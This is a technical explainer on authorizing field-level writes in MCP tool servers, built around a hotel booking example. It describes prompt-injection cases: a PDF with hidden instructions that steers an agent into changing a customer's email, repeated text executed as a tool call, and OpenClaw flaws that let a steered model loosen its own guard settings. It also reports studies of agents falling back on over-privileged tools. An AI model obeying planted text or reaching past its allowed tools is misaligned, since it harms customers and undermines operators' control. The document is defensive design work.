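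The best count for running services comes from Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*. They took 28,715 candidate addresses from two search engines for internet-connected machines, sent each an MCP greeting and kept the 7,973 that replied correctly. Of these, 3,233 (40.55%) exposed their tools with no authentication, 2,428 used OAuth and 2,312 used a fixed token or key.

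Many of the open servers probably hold nothing of value, since most of those that Zhou and colleagues sampled were tests or demonstrations. But one was a company's internal customer database, which let anyone query more than 5,000 records with names, phone numbers and addresses.

OAuth did not guarantee safety either. The team could fully test only 119 of the OAuth servers, and all 119 had at least one flaw in the login process. Some of these flaws could let an attacker take over an account. A correct `may_edit` check can't stop that attacker, because the server has already identified them as the account's owner.

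In *Exposed by Design*, Padilla (2026) checked more than login by sending test calls to tools. Working alone in July 2026, he confirmed 640 servers on the public internet, audited 414 of them and reported 68 vulnerabilities. His main figure is that 91.8% of the audited servers lacked OAuth. He sometimes calls these servers unauthenticated, but some used fixed tokens or keys. In the one scan where he counted servers that required no credential at all, he found 106 out of 464, or 23%. He also writes that he tested only servers with no authentication requirement, so the audit can't show how common good protection is.

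Akamai studied a different sample, the roughly 300 official MCP servers, and reports vulnerabilities in three widely used projects. The worst, in a server for the Apache Pinot database, let anyone who could reach the server run queries without logging in, and it received the maximum severity score of 10.0.

These studies cover missing authentication, missing authorisation or badly handled input. None tested whether a server compares a submitted record with the stored one, so none gives a rate for unchecked updates. A server could pass Huang's detector and still let Okafor change booking 24's price to 1.

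The same goes for the figure of 253 vulnerabilities in 118 MCP servers, reported in October 2026. It comes from Ananto, Prevost-Avenel and colleagues (2026), in *ToFu*. Their program reads a tool's description, works out which security checks should apply to each argument and then bombards the tool with hostile values, a technique called fuzzing. They ran it on 273 servers and verified the results by hand:

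| Class | Bugs |
|---|---|
| Reflected output (the tool returns hostile input without neutralising it) | 115 |
| Path traversal (the tool reaches files outside its folder) | 64 |
| Log injection (input forges entries in a log) | 58 |
| Server-side request forgery (the tool contacts addresses it should not) | 7 |
| Data exfiltration | 5 |
| Operating-system command injection | 3 |
| Leftover temporary file | 1 |

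No class involves the caller's rights or the fields of a record. The program tests one call at a time, so it would not test a read together with the write that depends on it. Ananto and colleagues leave sequences of calls to future work. The program also could do little to test servers that wrap business systems, because many of their tools failed without an account. On a server for Google Workspace, only one tool ever succeeded.

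### When the user does have the right

Delegated rights solve Hardy's problem, in which the person making the request lacked the right, but they may not be enough. An agent that can do only what its user could do by hand gives nobody new powers, and the hotel has a single set of permissions to maintain.

In a prompt injection, the person who lacks the privilege is whoever wrote the planted text. When a stranger's email steers the receptionist's assistant, the stranger is what *Proof-of-Continuity* calls the user who lacks the privilege, and the assistant is still the deputy. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) describes this as "The agent is authorized; the use is not intended."

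SC Media's *After the identity fix* (2026), a commentary by the security engineer Nik Kale, describes a more damaging hypothetical case. A user asks an agent to summarise a PDF that contains hidden instructions. The agent follows them, changing a customer's email address to the attacker's and triggering a password reset. All the credentials and delegations are valid. The attack needs only a write tool and a model that follows the hidden instructions.

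A model can trigger a tool call just by repeating text. Ananto and colleagues asked a model to repeat a complete tool call written out as text, and the surrounding software treated the repeated text as a real call and ran it. They reproduced this in six agent frameworks. A well-formed call with a valid token is therefore not proof that the user wanted the change, or even that the model chose to make it.

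Kale proposes that the application, not the model, sign a record of the user's request and the operation it calls for. The tool would refuse any operation that doesn't match. This would stop the PDF attack, since a request for a summary calls for no write. It would offer less protection if the user asked to correct the customer's phone number, because that request calls for an update. A planted change of email address could be included in the same call unless the signed record also named the field and its new value. Kale also suggests splitting risky writes into a draft and a separate commit, with a person's approval where needed.

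Open-ended requests are harder because something has to turn "process this morning's email" into a list of operations before the application can sign anything. If the model writes that list after reading the email, the attacker can influence it. Surapani and colleagues argue that authorisation should also depend on where the content behind a call came from, so that a stranger's email could inform a write but not authorise one. The hotel's server receives only the finished call, so the application running the agent would have to track what the model had read and where it came from.

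## Limiting which fields a tool can change

Okafor may edit booking 24 but not its price. To enforce that limit, the hotel first has to define *W(p, s)* in code, and a short function is enough:

```python
def editable_fields(p, s):
    if p.role == "receptionist":
        return {"start_date", "guests", "price", "status"}
    if p.name == s["customer"] and s["status"] == "confirmed":
        return {"start_date", "guests"}
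    return set()
```

A real system would compare customer numbers, since two guests can share a name. The function is an allowlist, so if the hotel adds a `discount` field, customers can't change it until a developer adds it to their line. `id` and `version` don't appear in it because only the server sets them. After Okafor checks in and the status changes, the same call returns an empty set.

The hotel can apply this set in the tool's input schema, the server's code and the data store. Each can express a different part of *W(p, s)*, so none makes the others redundant.

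### The input schema

If a field is missing from the schema, the model has no listed argument in which to put a new value. For an assistant that serves customers, the hotel could describe the arguments of `update_booking` like this:

```json
{
  "type": "object",
  "properties": {
    "id": { "type": "integer" },
    "start_date": { "type": "string", "format": "date" },
    "guests": { "type": "integer", "minimum": 1 }
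  },
  "required": ["id"],
  "additionalProperties": false
}
```

Setting `additionalProperties` to false in the schema's last line matters as much as leaving out the price field. MCP servers describe arguments in JSON Schema, which accepts unlisted fields unless the schema forbids them. Model Context Protocol gives the example of a tool that takes no arguments. The tool accepts only an empty object if `additionalProperties` is false, but any object if that line is missing. If the hotel left the line out, a call containing `"price": 1` would pass validation, and a handler that saved every argument it received would save the price. The server has to run this validation itself, because a caller can bypass the client.

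The protocol lets a server return different tools to callers with different permissions, so receptionists could get a version of `update_booking` that includes `price`. But the schema can't vary with a booking's state, because the client fetches it before the model has chosen a booking, and the protocol forbids a server from changing the tool list as a side effect of other requests on the connection. The same schema has to serve both booking 24, which is confirmed, and a booking whose guest has already checked in.

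### The server's code

Only the server's own code has both the caller and the stored record to hand when the write arrives. After checking that the principal may act on the booking, it can copy the permitted fields one by one:

```python
allowed = editable_fields(p, s)
extra = args.keys() - allowed - {"id"}
if extra:
    raise PermissionError("You may not change: " + ", ".join(sorted(extra)))
for f in allowed & args.keys():
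    s[f] = args[f]
```

The loop at the end would keep a submitted price out of the stored record even without the check above it. But without the check, the server would silently drop the price and report success, and the assistant might tell Okafor about a discount that the hotel never gave. With the check, a call that sets `guests` to 3 and `price` to 1 fails as a whole, and the booking stays at two guests.

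The wording of the refusal can also help the assistant correct its call. MCP separates protocol errors, such as a call to an unknown tool, from tool execution errors, such as a value out of range. Clients should pass tool execution errors to the model so that it can fix the call. An assistant that receives "You may not change: price" can retry with the guest number alone and tell Okafor to ask the front desk about the price.

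This code suits partial updates. Full-record writes include every field, so the check would reject even legitimate ones unless the server first works out which values differ.

### The data store

Databases can restrict writes by column. In a database such as PostgreSQL, the hotel could give the customer-facing assistant its own account:

```sql
GRANT SELECT ON bookings TO customer_assistant;
GRANT UPDATE (start_date, guests, version) ON bookings TO customer_assistant;
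```

An attempt to update `price` from this account fails even if a developer forgot the allowlist in the code. This works only if the account has no right to update the whole table, since that would include the price. These grants are a coarse version of *W(p, s)* because they apply to the account, not to Okafor, and are the same for confirmed and finished bookings. They still limit what a faulty tool can do.

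Some platforms apply field rules to each user. Salesforce, which sells software for managing customer records, hosts MCP servers for its platform. Salesforce's *SObject Mutations* documents one that can create and update records but not delete them. The server's `updateSobjectRecord` tool takes a record type, an identifier and a `body` of field names and values. Fields the caller omits keep their values.

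The schema defines `body` only as an object, so it doesn't limit which fields an agent can set. Those limits come from field-level security, the settings that determine which fields each user may edit. The server applies the signed-in user's settings to every write, so an agent "cannot set a field the user cannot edit". Administrators can also write guidance that the model receives with a record's schema. This guidance may prevent mistakes, but it doesn't block writes as the security settings do.

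Salesforce's design makes a very general tool reasonably safe if administrators have set permissions carefully. Many won't have set them with agents in mind, and users may have permission to edit fields that their old screens never showed.

### Partial updates and field masks

The rules for partial updates differ between APIs, and a model that guesses wrong can erase data.

One common format comes from Hoffman and Snell (2014), in *JSON Merge Patch*. The caller sends a fragment shaped like the record, and the server merges it in. Suppose the hotel adds a list of extras and a set of contact details to each booking, so that booking 24 includes:

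```json
{
  "guests": 2,
  "price": 1000,
  "extras": ["breakfast", "parking"],
  "contact": { "email": "okafor@example.com", "phone": "555-0142" }
}
```

Okafor asks for a third guest and a cot, and no longer wants the hotel to keep the phone number. The model sends this patch:

```json
{
  "guests": 3,
  "extras": ["cot"],
  "contact": { "phone": null }
}
```

The server goes through the patch field by field:

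- A null value deletes the field, so the phone number disappears.
- If the value is an object, the server applies the same rules inside it, so the email address survives.
- Any other value, including a list, replaces the stored one, so `guests` becomes 3 and `extras` becomes a list containing only the cot.
- If the record lacks the field, the server adds it.

Okafor now has a cot but no longer has breakfast or parking. The format cannot change part of a list, so the model has to read the list, add the cot to its copy and send the whole list back. The partial update therefore still replaces that entire field, and a model can drop an entry or work from an old copy.

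A null value in a patch deletes the field, so a model that sends null for every optional argument it has no value for would delete those fields by accident. A patch that isn't an object, such as a bare list, replaces the entire record.

Hoffman and Snell make the server responsible for deciding whether the caller may request a change, but their specification does not cover how the server should decide.

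Google's APIs use a separate list of fields instead. Google's *Standard methods* tells API designers to accept an `update_mask` with each partial update:

```http
PATCH /v1/bookings/24?update_mask=guests

{ "guests": 3, "price": 1 }
```

The server changes the number of guests and ignores the price, because the mask doesn't name it. This helps when a model sends back its whole copy, since accidental changes outside the mask have no effect. A mask also lets the server distinguish clearing a field from leaving it alone. According to *Partial updates & field masks*, a tutorial on API design, a server should clear a field that the mask names and the body omits.

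Google's *Field masks* allows paths into nested objects, such as `contact.phone`, but a standard mask can name a list only as a whole. A server must reject `extras.0`, so a mask for updating the cot has to name the entire `extras` list, which causes the same difficulty as before.

APIs differ in how they handle a request without a mask. Google's general rule is that the server should update every field to which the request gives a non-empty value. If the server counts `false` as empty, a caller who sends `false` to switch breakfast off may change nothing. The API Gateway call described earlier overwrites all fields. In Google Cloud's *google.cloud.datacatalog v1beta1.types.UpdateTaxonomyRequest*, the mask defaults to every field that the API allows callers to update. A developer who wraps such an API for an agent should make the mask a required argument or, better, have the server code fill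 it in.

None of this makes a mask a permission. The model writes it, so nothing stops the model from writing this:

```http
PATCH /v1/bookings/24?update_mask=guests,price

{ "guests": 3, "price": 1 }
```

A mask lists the fields the caller wants to change, and the server must still check that the caller may change them. If *M* is the set of fields in the mask, the condition is *M ⊆ W(p, s)*. The server must expand the mask before testing it. Google's special value `*` stands for full replacement, so it includes the price. Likewise, `contact` includes everything inside that object, so the server must reject it from a caller who may change only `contact.phone`.

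Designers disagree about what to do when a mask names a read-only field. Google requires the server to ignore fields that only the server can set, so that callers can use one mask for reading a record and writing it back. The tutorial recommends an error, because otherwise the caller believes that the update happened. Google's rule is convenient for ordinary programs, and its design rules also ask the server to return the updated resource, where a careful caller would see the old price. With agents an error seems safer, because a model may report success without rereading the record. An error matters even more when staff may change a field but the caller may not, because the server is then refusing permission, and doing so silently would mislead the customer.

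### Partial updates that replace more than they seem to

LangSmith, LangChain's platform for building and running agents, has an endpoint that updates an agent's configuration. LangChain's *Update an agent* describes the request as sparse and states that omitted fields stay unchanged, but this holds only at the top level. The server merges simple values such as the agent's name but replaces nested objects, including `permissions` and `tools`, in full.

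The `permissions` object determines who can see an agent, what level of access the rest of the workspace has, and which named users may read, run or update it. Suppose an agent is visible only to its owner and a few colleagues, and someone asks an assistant to let the workspace run it. The natural request is:

```json
{ "permissions": { "tenant_access_level": "run" } }
```

Here the server discards the old object, along with its visibility setting and list of named users, whereas a merge patch would change only one value. LangChain documents that new agents are visible to the whole workspace by default, but doesn't specify what an update uses for missing values. If the same defaults applied, a one-word edit would expose a private agent to the whole workspace.

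The `tools` object carries a similar risk. It holds both the list of tools an agent can call and the rules for which calls need a person's approval. A caller who adds a tool and sends only the new list could erase the approval rules, even though nobody asked for that and the request looks like a routine addition.

An allowlist of top-level field names doesn't help here, because a principal who is allowed to change `permissions.tenant_access_level` might not be allowed to change `permissions.shared_users`. *W(p, s)* therefore has to specify nested fields. As in a full-record write, a field missing from the replacement counts as changed. A simpler approach is to give the agent a tool that sets only the access level and have the server fill in the rest of the object from the stored copy.

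Databricks, a data-platform company, has a beta endpoint for updating the tools of its supervisor agents. The endpoint accepts an `update_mask`, and its request format includes the tool's type and target, but Databricks' *Update* states that only the `description` field can change. A caller may therefore name any field in the mask, but the server separately limits which fields can change.

Callers who need to change another field must delete the tool and create it again. The limit on updates is therefore only as strong as the controls on deletion and creation. If the hotel's assistant could cancel a booking and create a new one at any price, protecting `price` in `update_booking` would achieve little.

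### One general tool or several narrow ones

The hotel could go further and drop `update_booking` from the customer's assistant altogether. It would offer tools for particular tasks instead, such as `change_guest_number`, which takes a booking number and a number of guests:

```python
def change_guest_number(token, booking_id, guests):
    p = verify(token)
    s = database.load("bookings", booking_id)
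    if s is None or not may_edit(p, s):
        raise PermissionError("No such booking")
    if "guests" not in editable_fields(p, s):
        raise PermissionError("The guest number can no longer change")
    s["guests"] = guests
    s["price"] = price_for(s)
    database.save("bookings", s)
    return s
```

`price_for` calculates the new price from the hotel's rates and the stored booking. The tool has no argument for a price, unlike the action that Tenable's researchers used to get their $0 trip, which accepted one.

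A server-computed value is only as trustworthy as its inputs. If the tool also accepted a room rate or a discount percentage, Okafor could set the price indirectly. Adding a guest would also overwrite any price a receptionist had agreed by hand, such as 900. The hotel can avoid this by storing the discount in a separate field that only staff may edit, and having `price_for` apply it.

Computing the price also complicates the column grants above, because the tool's database account now needs to write to `price`. One solution is to put the calculation in a stored procedure, a function inside the database that can run with its owner's rights. The tool's account can then call the procedure but not update the column directly.

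Google's API rules support the same division for a different reason. Under those rules, update methods should not trigger side effects, and callers must not set state fields through them. A cancellation might release the room and send a refund, so it should have a separate method. The hotel would therefore remove `status` from its general update tool.

In October 2025, GitHub merged the `create_issue` and `update_issue` tools of its MCP server into a single tool, `issue_write`, with an argument to select the operation. In April 2026, a contributor proposed splitting it up again. According to the proposal, *OSS granular PRs and issues toolsets* (mattdholloway, 2026), an operator had to enable all of `issue_write` or none of it. The proposal added 20 narrow tools for issues and pull requests (proposed code changes), including `update_issue_title` and `update_issue_labels`, so an operator could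 let an agent label issues without letting it close them. StackScout (2026), a site that tracks developer tools, lists narrow tools for issue fields among the features of the server's version 1.0.0, released on 16 April.

The narrow tools limit what a model can do through this server, but they need the same `repo` scope as the tools they replace. Anyone who obtained the token, or an agent that could also run commands with it, could still change the other fields.

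### What narrow tools cost

Every tool definition adds to the text that the model reads. *The 99% Success Paradox* (2026) cites an example from Anthropic in which 58 tool definitions took up about 55,000 tokens, the word fragments that models process. In January 2026, GitHub merged its tools for managing projects, which cut their definitions by about 23,000 tokens, or half.

Models also choose tools less accurately from longer lists. *HumanMCP* (2026) tested three small models and found that each lost 9 to 10 percentage points of accuracy as the list grew from 10 tools to 100. Gemini 2.0 Flash started at 98.4% and lost 10.2 points. These models are old, so the size of the drop may not apply to current ones. *How Many Tools Should an LLM Agent See?* (2026) cites research showing that similar tools also cause errors, and tools that each change one field of a booking would be very similar.

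*MCP-GRANITE Benchmark* (Paschalides, Symeonides and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct comparison. It tests four interfaces that offer the same functions through eight to ten single-operation tools, four task-level tools, two tools that separate reading from writing, or one tool for everything. Nine models small enough to run locally attempted 81 scenarios, three times with each interface.

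The four-tool version did best, improving task completion by 16.4% over the single-operation tools and by 33.6% over one tool for everything. When given only that one tool, the models finished 28.2% of runs without calling it. The gaps might be smaller for larger models, and all the scenarios came from settings such as smart homes and farm sensors.

Part of the advantage probably comes from shorter tasks. Switching on a house's night security took eight calls with single-operation tools and three with task-level ones. This suggests the hotel should design tools around what customers ask for, not around columns in its database. A `change_stay` tool that takes a date and a number of guests would let Okafor change them together. With a separate tool for each, the first call might succeed and the second fail, leaving a booking Okafor never wanted.

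Each model can also be given only a small number of tools. The server can list only the tools that the caller's permissions allow, and since December 2025 GitHub has let operators select individual tools by name. A customer's assistant might need four tools, and a receptionist's might have a dozen.

Adding more tools means more code that can contain bugs. An automated review of the first version of GitHub's narrow tools found that the one for submitting a pending code review could pick up another user's review. The tool for changing labels rejected an empty list, so an agent couldn't remove the last label from an issue. A second developer fixed several such bugs by having the narrow tools call the functions that the older tools already used, which also shortened the proposal by about 190 lines. The hotel can likewise have every narrow tool save through one shared function that applies `editable_fields`.

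Using a separate tool for each task is also less flexible. If Okafor asks for something that no tool covers, the assistant has to pass the request to a person. This is tolerable for a hotel, but impractical for a platform such as Salesforce, where each customer defines its own fields. There, a general tool with permissions in the data store makes more sense.

Narrow tools are much less useful if the general one remains available beside them. In *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) tested eleven models on 544 tasks. Each task came with six tools, three with limited permissions and three with broad ones, and any of the six could do the job. The limited tools sometimes failed with a temporary error. Six models chose a broad tool too early in more than 30% of tasks, while Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 stayed below 10%.

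In *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (2026), Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues tried to stop agents from choosing tools with more privilege than they needed by adding each tool's privilege level to its description. In some runs, they also instructed the model to prefer the least powerful tool. In one task, the agent had to change an employee's manager. It could use a tool that updated that field through the normal personnel system, or one that wrote straight to the database and skipped the checks.

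For the model Qwen3.5-397B, the notes cut the rate of premature use of broad tools from 38.4% to 19.1%, and the notes and instruction together cut it to 2.9%. But that rate excludes any use of a broad tool after the model has tried each modest tool once. With both the notes and the instruction, the model still used a broad tool at some point in 39.3% of tasks, even though a second try at any modest tool would have worked. Newer models may behave better, but the hotel doesn't have to rely on that. If `change_guest_number` fails and the assistant also has an unrestricted `update_booking`, it can fall back on that tool, which accepts a price. Without `update_booking`, it can only retry or tell Okafor that the change failed.

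## Comparing the submitted record with the stored one

The hotel may have to keep `update_booking`, perhaps because its booking system accepts only full records. Every call then includes a price, so the server must check whether the price would change.

### The algorithm

This handler compares the two records before it saves anything:

```python
MISSING = object()

def diff(s, r):
    return {f for f in s.keys() | r.keys()
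            if s.get(f, MISSING) != r.get(f, MISSING)}

def update_booking(token, r):
    p = verify(token)
    with database.transaction():
        s = database.load_for_update("bookings", r["id"])
        if s is None or not may_edit(p, s):
            raise PermissionError("No such booking")
        # version check goes here
        proposed = parse_booking(r)
        proposed["version"] = s["version"]
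        changed = diff(s, proposed)
        forbidden = changed - editable_fields(p, s)
        if forbidden:
            raise PermissionError("You may not change: " + ", ".join(sorted(forbidden)))
        # business rules go here
        if changed:
            proposed["version"] += 1
            database.save("bookings", proposed)
        return {"changed": sorted(changed), "version": proposed["version"]}
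```

`load_for_update` reads the booking and locks it until the transaction ends. Without the lock, a receptionist could check in Okafor between the load and the save. The handler would then test the change against the permissions for a confirmed booking, and its save would also undo the check-in. A transaction alone does not always prevent this, because under PostgreSQL's default settings two transactions can read the same row and the later save can overwrite the earlier one.

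`parse_booking` turns the arguments into the types that the database stores and rejects unknown fields. The handler then copies in the stored version number, so the counter never counts as a change. Take the call that Okafor's assistant sent earlier, with a third guest and a price of 1:

| Field | Stored | Submitted | In the diff | Okafor may change it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `id` | 24 | 24 | No | No |
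| `customer` | M. Okafor | M. Okafor | No | No |
| `start_date` | 2026-12-10 | 2026-12-10 | No | Yes |
| `guests` | 2 | 3 | Yes | Yes |
| `price` | 1000 | 1 | Yes | No |
| `status` | confirmed | confirmed | No | No |

`price` is the only field in the diff that Okafor can't edit, so the handler refuses the whole call and the booking stays at version 7. If the assistant tries again with the stored price of 1000, the diff contains only `guests`, so the save succeeds and the handler returns `{"changed": ["guests"], "version": 8}`.

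That reply is more useful than "Booking updated". If Okafor asked for a new date and the reply lists `guests`, the application can catch the mismatch in ordinary code instead of relying on the model to notice it.

Comparing values can leak a little information about hidden fields. Suppose the booking has a `staff_note` that Okafor can neither read nor change. The server would refuse a wrong guess at the note but accept a correct one, because nothing would change, so Okafor could use the responses to test guesses. The server should therefore reject any submitted value for a field the caller can't read, whether or not it matches.

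### Where two records are hard to compare

A diff can report a change where there is none, which makes the server refuse a legitimate write. It can also miss a real change and let it through, which is worse because nobody finds out.

The comparison needs to distinguish a missing field from a null value. For example, a null `checkout` time in a booking might mean that the guest can leave at any hour, while a missing field means the standard 11 o'clock. In Python, `s.get("checkout")` returns `None` for both, so a diff that uses it would miss a change from one to the other. The `MISSING` marker in the code above keeps the two cases separate.

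A missing field in a request is also ambiguous, because it means one thing in a full-record write and another in a partial update. The server can avoid this confusion by applying its own update rules first and then comparing two complete records. Update conventions can vary even within one product. OpenClaw keeps its settings in one configuration record, and its *Config RPC (programmatic updates)* describes an endpoint where null deletes a setting. But in OpenClaw's setup agent, null does not delete anything, and removing a setting takes a separate `config unset` command.

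Nested objects need a diff that goes down into them. If Okafor may change `contact.phone` but not `contact.email`, it isn't enough to learn that `contact` has changed:

```python
def diff(a, b, path=()):
    if isinstance(a, dict) and isinstance(b, dict):
        changed = set()
        for k in a.keys() | b.keys():
            changed |= diff(a.get(k, MISSING), b.get(k, MISSING), path + (k,))
        return changed
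    return set() if a == b else {path}
```

A new phone number now appears as `("contact", "phone")`. The path is a sequence of keys rather than a dot-separated string because a key can contain a dot. If a caller replaces the entire `contact` object with null, the function returns only `("contact",)`. An allowlist that contains only the phone number rejects this change, but a denylist that contains only the email address would accept it, even though it deletes the email address. The allowlist can be too strict, though. Okafor couldn't add a phone number to a booking with no contact details unless the server treats a missing object as an empty one.

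Lists are harder, because the server has to decide which old entry corresponds to which new one. Suppose a group booking lists its rooms:

```json
"rooms": [
  { "id": "r1", "type": "single", "rate": 400 },
  { "id": "r2", "type": "double", "rate": 600 }
]
```

The customer may remove a room but may not change a rate. If the assistant removes `r1` and the server matches entries by position, it compares the old single room with the double room. The rate then appears to have risen from 400 to 600, so the server rejects an allowed change. Matching by `id` correctly shows that one room was removed.

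Matching entries by identifier can also cause problems. A submission could contain two entries called `r2` with different rates, and the comparison might read one while the save keeps the other, so the server should reject duplicates. An entry with a new identifier has no old version to compare against, so adding one needs a separate permission and the server has to set its rate. Order can matter too, because in a list of rules where the first match wins, swapping two entries changes what the system does even if the entries themselves are unchanged. Kubernetes, a system for running software across many machines, handles this with a schema that declares whether a list is a set, a map matched by certain keys, or a single value to replace whole.

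A model that receives only the first part of a long list may also send that part back as the whole list, which would delete the remaining entries. OpenClaw's documentation gives this as the reason its endpoint rejects a patch that would remove entries from a list unless the caller names that list in an argument called `replacePaths`. Like a field mask, `replacePaths` is supplied by the caller, so it prevents accidental deletions but does not authorize intentional ones.

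The same value can arrive in different forms. `"2026-12-10"` and `"2026-12-10T00:00:00Z"` may be the same arrival date, and `1000`, `1000.00` and `"1000"` may be the same price. Comparing these as raw text would report changes that don't exist. Python's `==` treats `1` and `True` as equal, so it would miss a change from the number to the flag. The server can avoid both problems by converting the submission with the same code the database layer uses, including rounding, and then comparing typed values. It should not ignore other differences, such as capitalization, unless the rest of the system does too.

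Defaults cause trouble when a read fills them in. Suppose booking 24 has no `breakfast` field, so `get_booking` returns the hotel's default, `false`, and the assistant sends it back. A server with a strict diff treats this as a new field and refuses the write. A lenient server saves it, so booking 24 stays at `false` even if the hotel later makes breakfast free for everyone. To avoid both problems, the server can drop a submitted value that equals the default when the stored record leaves the field unset. OpenClaw distinguishes deliberate values from filled-in defaults by the kind of call. A patch records any value the caller states explicitly, even one equal to the current default, while defaults the caller didn't touch stay out of the file.

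The last case is masked secrets. A well-designed server hides passwords and tokens from the model, so a read might return `"token": "****"`. If the model copies the asterisks into its submission and the server saves them, the token is lost. The server therefore has to restore the stored secret before it computes the diff. OpenClaw does this, and its successful replies include `changedPaths`, a list of the settings that differ once the submission has been validated and its secrets restored. The list contains paths but no values, so it is safe to show the model, and it is empty when nothing changed.

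Restoring a secret is safe only in the same place in the same record. Even then, if the hotel stores a partner's web address with the token it sends there, an agent could change the address and leave the asterisks unchanged. The server would restore the token and send it to the new address. The server should therefore require someone to enter the token again whenever the address changes.

### Firestore, Kubernetes and SQL triggers

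Several widely used systems pass both the submitted and stored versions of a record to a rule that runs before the save, so developers don't always have to write the comparison themselves.

Firestore, Google's document database for web and mobile apps, has a function for exactly this. A developer writes security rules, and the server evaluates them on each request from an app:

```javascript
match /bookings/{id} {
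  allow update: if request.auth.uid == resource.data.customer_id
    && resource.data.status == "confirmed"
    && request.resource.data.diff(resource.data).affectedKeys()
         .hasOnly(["start_date", "guests", "version"])
    && request.resource.data.version == resource.data.version + 1;
}
```

`resource.data` is the stored document, and `request.resource.data` is the document as it would be after the write, even if the app sent only a few fields. `affectedKeys` returns every top-level field that the write would add, remove or change, and `hasOnly` checks that all of them are on an allowlist. A change to `contact.phone` appears as `contact`, so a rule for the phone number alone needs a second `diff` on the nested object. The last line requires each write to raise the counter by exactly one, which also blocks a write based on an older copy.

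These rules apply to requests from apps, but Firestore's server libraries bypass them because Google treats code on a developer's own server as trusted. An MCP server that uses one of those libraries gets no protection from the rule above.

Kubernetes runs its admission rules after it has identified the caller and checked the caller's general permissions, but before it stores anything. A rule can refer to `object`, the proposed version with any patch already applied, and `oldObject`, the existing one. This fragment lets an operations agent change how many copies of a program run, but not which program:

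```yaml
matchConditions:
  - name: only-the-agent
    expression: "request.userInfo.username == 'system:serviceaccount:ops:assistant'"
validations:
  - expression: "object.spec.template == oldObject.spec.template"
    message: "The assistant may not change the containers."
```

The first expression limits the rule to the agent's own account, so human administrators keep their full rights. Kubernetes has no built-in equivalent of `affectedKeys`, and developers usually compare particular fields, as this rule does. The rule is therefore a denylist, and the agent can still change anything outside `template` unless another rule covers it.

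Relational databases offer triggers, functions that run on each change to a table. In PostgreSQL, a trigger on an update receives the existing row as `OLD` and the proposed one as `NEW`:

```sql
CREATE FUNCTION guard_booking() RETURNS trigger AS $$
BEGIN
  IF current_user = 'customer_assistant'
     AND to_jsonb(NEW) - ARRAY['start_date', 'guests', 'version']
         IS DISTINCT FROM
         to_jsonb(OLD) - ARRAY['start_date', 'guests', 'version']
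  THEN
    RAISE EXCEPTION 'You may change only the date and the number of guests';
  END IF;
  RETURN NEW;
END;
$$ LANGUAGE plpgsql;

CREATE TRIGGER guard_booking BEFORE UPDATE ON bookings
FOR EACH ROW EXECUTE FUNCTION guard_booking();
```

The function removes the three permitted columns from both rows and rejects the update if any other column differs. Like `editable_fields`, this is an allowlist, so it also protects columns that the hotel adds later. It suits full-record writes better than the column grants described earlier, because a grant rejects any statement that sets `price`, even to its present value, while the trigger rejects only a change.

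The trigger has access to the database account but not to Okafor's identity. For it to apply limits that vary by user, the application has to pass the user's identity with each transaction, so the trigger is only as reliable as the code that passes it.

### How OpenClaw's guard fell behind

OpenClaw compared the submitted record with the stored one. The comparison was mostly sound, but it covered too few fields, so the model could still change settings that it should not have touched.

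The configuration belongs to OpenClaw's gateway, the server process that connects the model to chat apps and tools. In early 2026 the agent could edit this configuration with a `gateway` tool, using `config.patch` to merge a fragment into the current version or `config.apply` to replace all of it. Only the owner's sessions could use the tool, but a model in an owner's session may still read a stranger's email or web page.

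Before the fixes, the tool in OpenClaw's code handled a proposed change in five steps:

1. It fetched the current configuration from the gateway, together with a hash, a short fingerprint of its contents.
2. It built the proposed configuration. For `config.apply` this was the submission itself, and for `config.patch` it was the result of the merge.
3. It compared the two at six listed paths, all about how the agent runs commands, and refused the call if any of them differed.
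4. It refused any proposal that newly switched on a flag from OpenClaw's own list of dangerous ones. A flag that was already on didn't block unrelated edits.
5. It forwarded the original submission and a hash to the gateway, which did the saving.

If *P* is the set of protected paths, step 3 tests whether

*D(s, r) ∩ P = ∅*

while a field-level permission tests whether *D(s, r) ⊆ W(p, s)*. The two give the same answer only as long as *P* contains everything outside *W*. When developers add a setting and forget both lists, the first test lets the model change it and the second refuses.

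The lookup followed a path one key at a time and returned "undefined" as soon as it reached a list. A path into a list entry therefore gave "undefined" for both configurations, and the guard would have treated them as equal whatever the entry contained. The code did handle a group of settings that had an older name, by trying the old name if the new one held nothing.

The tool and the gateway exchanged separate messages, so the tool couldn't lock the configuration while it compared. Instead, the gateway refused any write whose hash, `baseHash`, didn't match the current configuration. But if the model left `baseHash` out, the tool filled in the hash it had just fetched. This caught changes made between the comparison and the save, but not earlier changes made since the model had last read the configuration, so the gateway could still accept a full replacement based on an hour-old copy.

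Step 5 carried another risk because the tool checked the configuration it had merged but sent the gateway the unmerged patch, which the gateway merged again. The check was valid only if both merges followed the same rules. The hotel's handler avoids this risk by saving the same `proposed` record it checked.

OSV's *GHSA-7jm2-g593-4qrc* (2026), published on 25 April, describes the first flaw. The guard didn't protect several groups of settings that only the operator should control, such as those for isolating the agent, authenticating callers and limiting network access. A model influenced by planted text could change them, and the changes would persist. The advisory rates the flaw 6.0 out of 10 (medium) and stresses that an outsider could reach the gateway this way only through the model. Version 2026.4.20 added more protected paths and extended the guard to individual agents' overrides and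 to patches to entries inside lists.

The longer list was still incomplete. OSV's *GHSA-cwj3-vqpp-pmxr* (2026) followed on 5 May, rated 8.8 (high). It explains that developers maintained the denylist by hand and the configuration "outgrew that denylist". The exposed settings now included some that controlled command execution, credential forwarding and the operator's own policies. Version 2026.4.23 replaced the denylist with an allowlist. According to OpenClaw's release notes (2026), the agent could then change only a narrow set of prompt and model settings, and those that control whether it answers in a group chat without being mentioned. Miggo, a security company that analysed the fix, reports that it rewrote the same guard function to reject any path not on its list.

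The two scores make the difference look slightly larger than it is, because they use different versions of the CVSS severity scale, 4.0 for the first and 3.1 for the second. Both CVE records, published on 11 May, use version 4.0. OSV's *CVE-2026-45001* (2026) lists the first flaw as having a high impact on integrity, a low one on confidentiality and none on availability. OSV's *CVE-2026-45006* (2026) lists the second as having a high impact on all three. Neither advisory reports an actual attack.

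That second record lists the flaw under CWE-184, MITRE's category for an incomplete list of disallowed inputs, while the first is listed under missing authorisation. Neither is listed under CWE-915, the category for mass assignment.

### Why the guard was in the agent's tool

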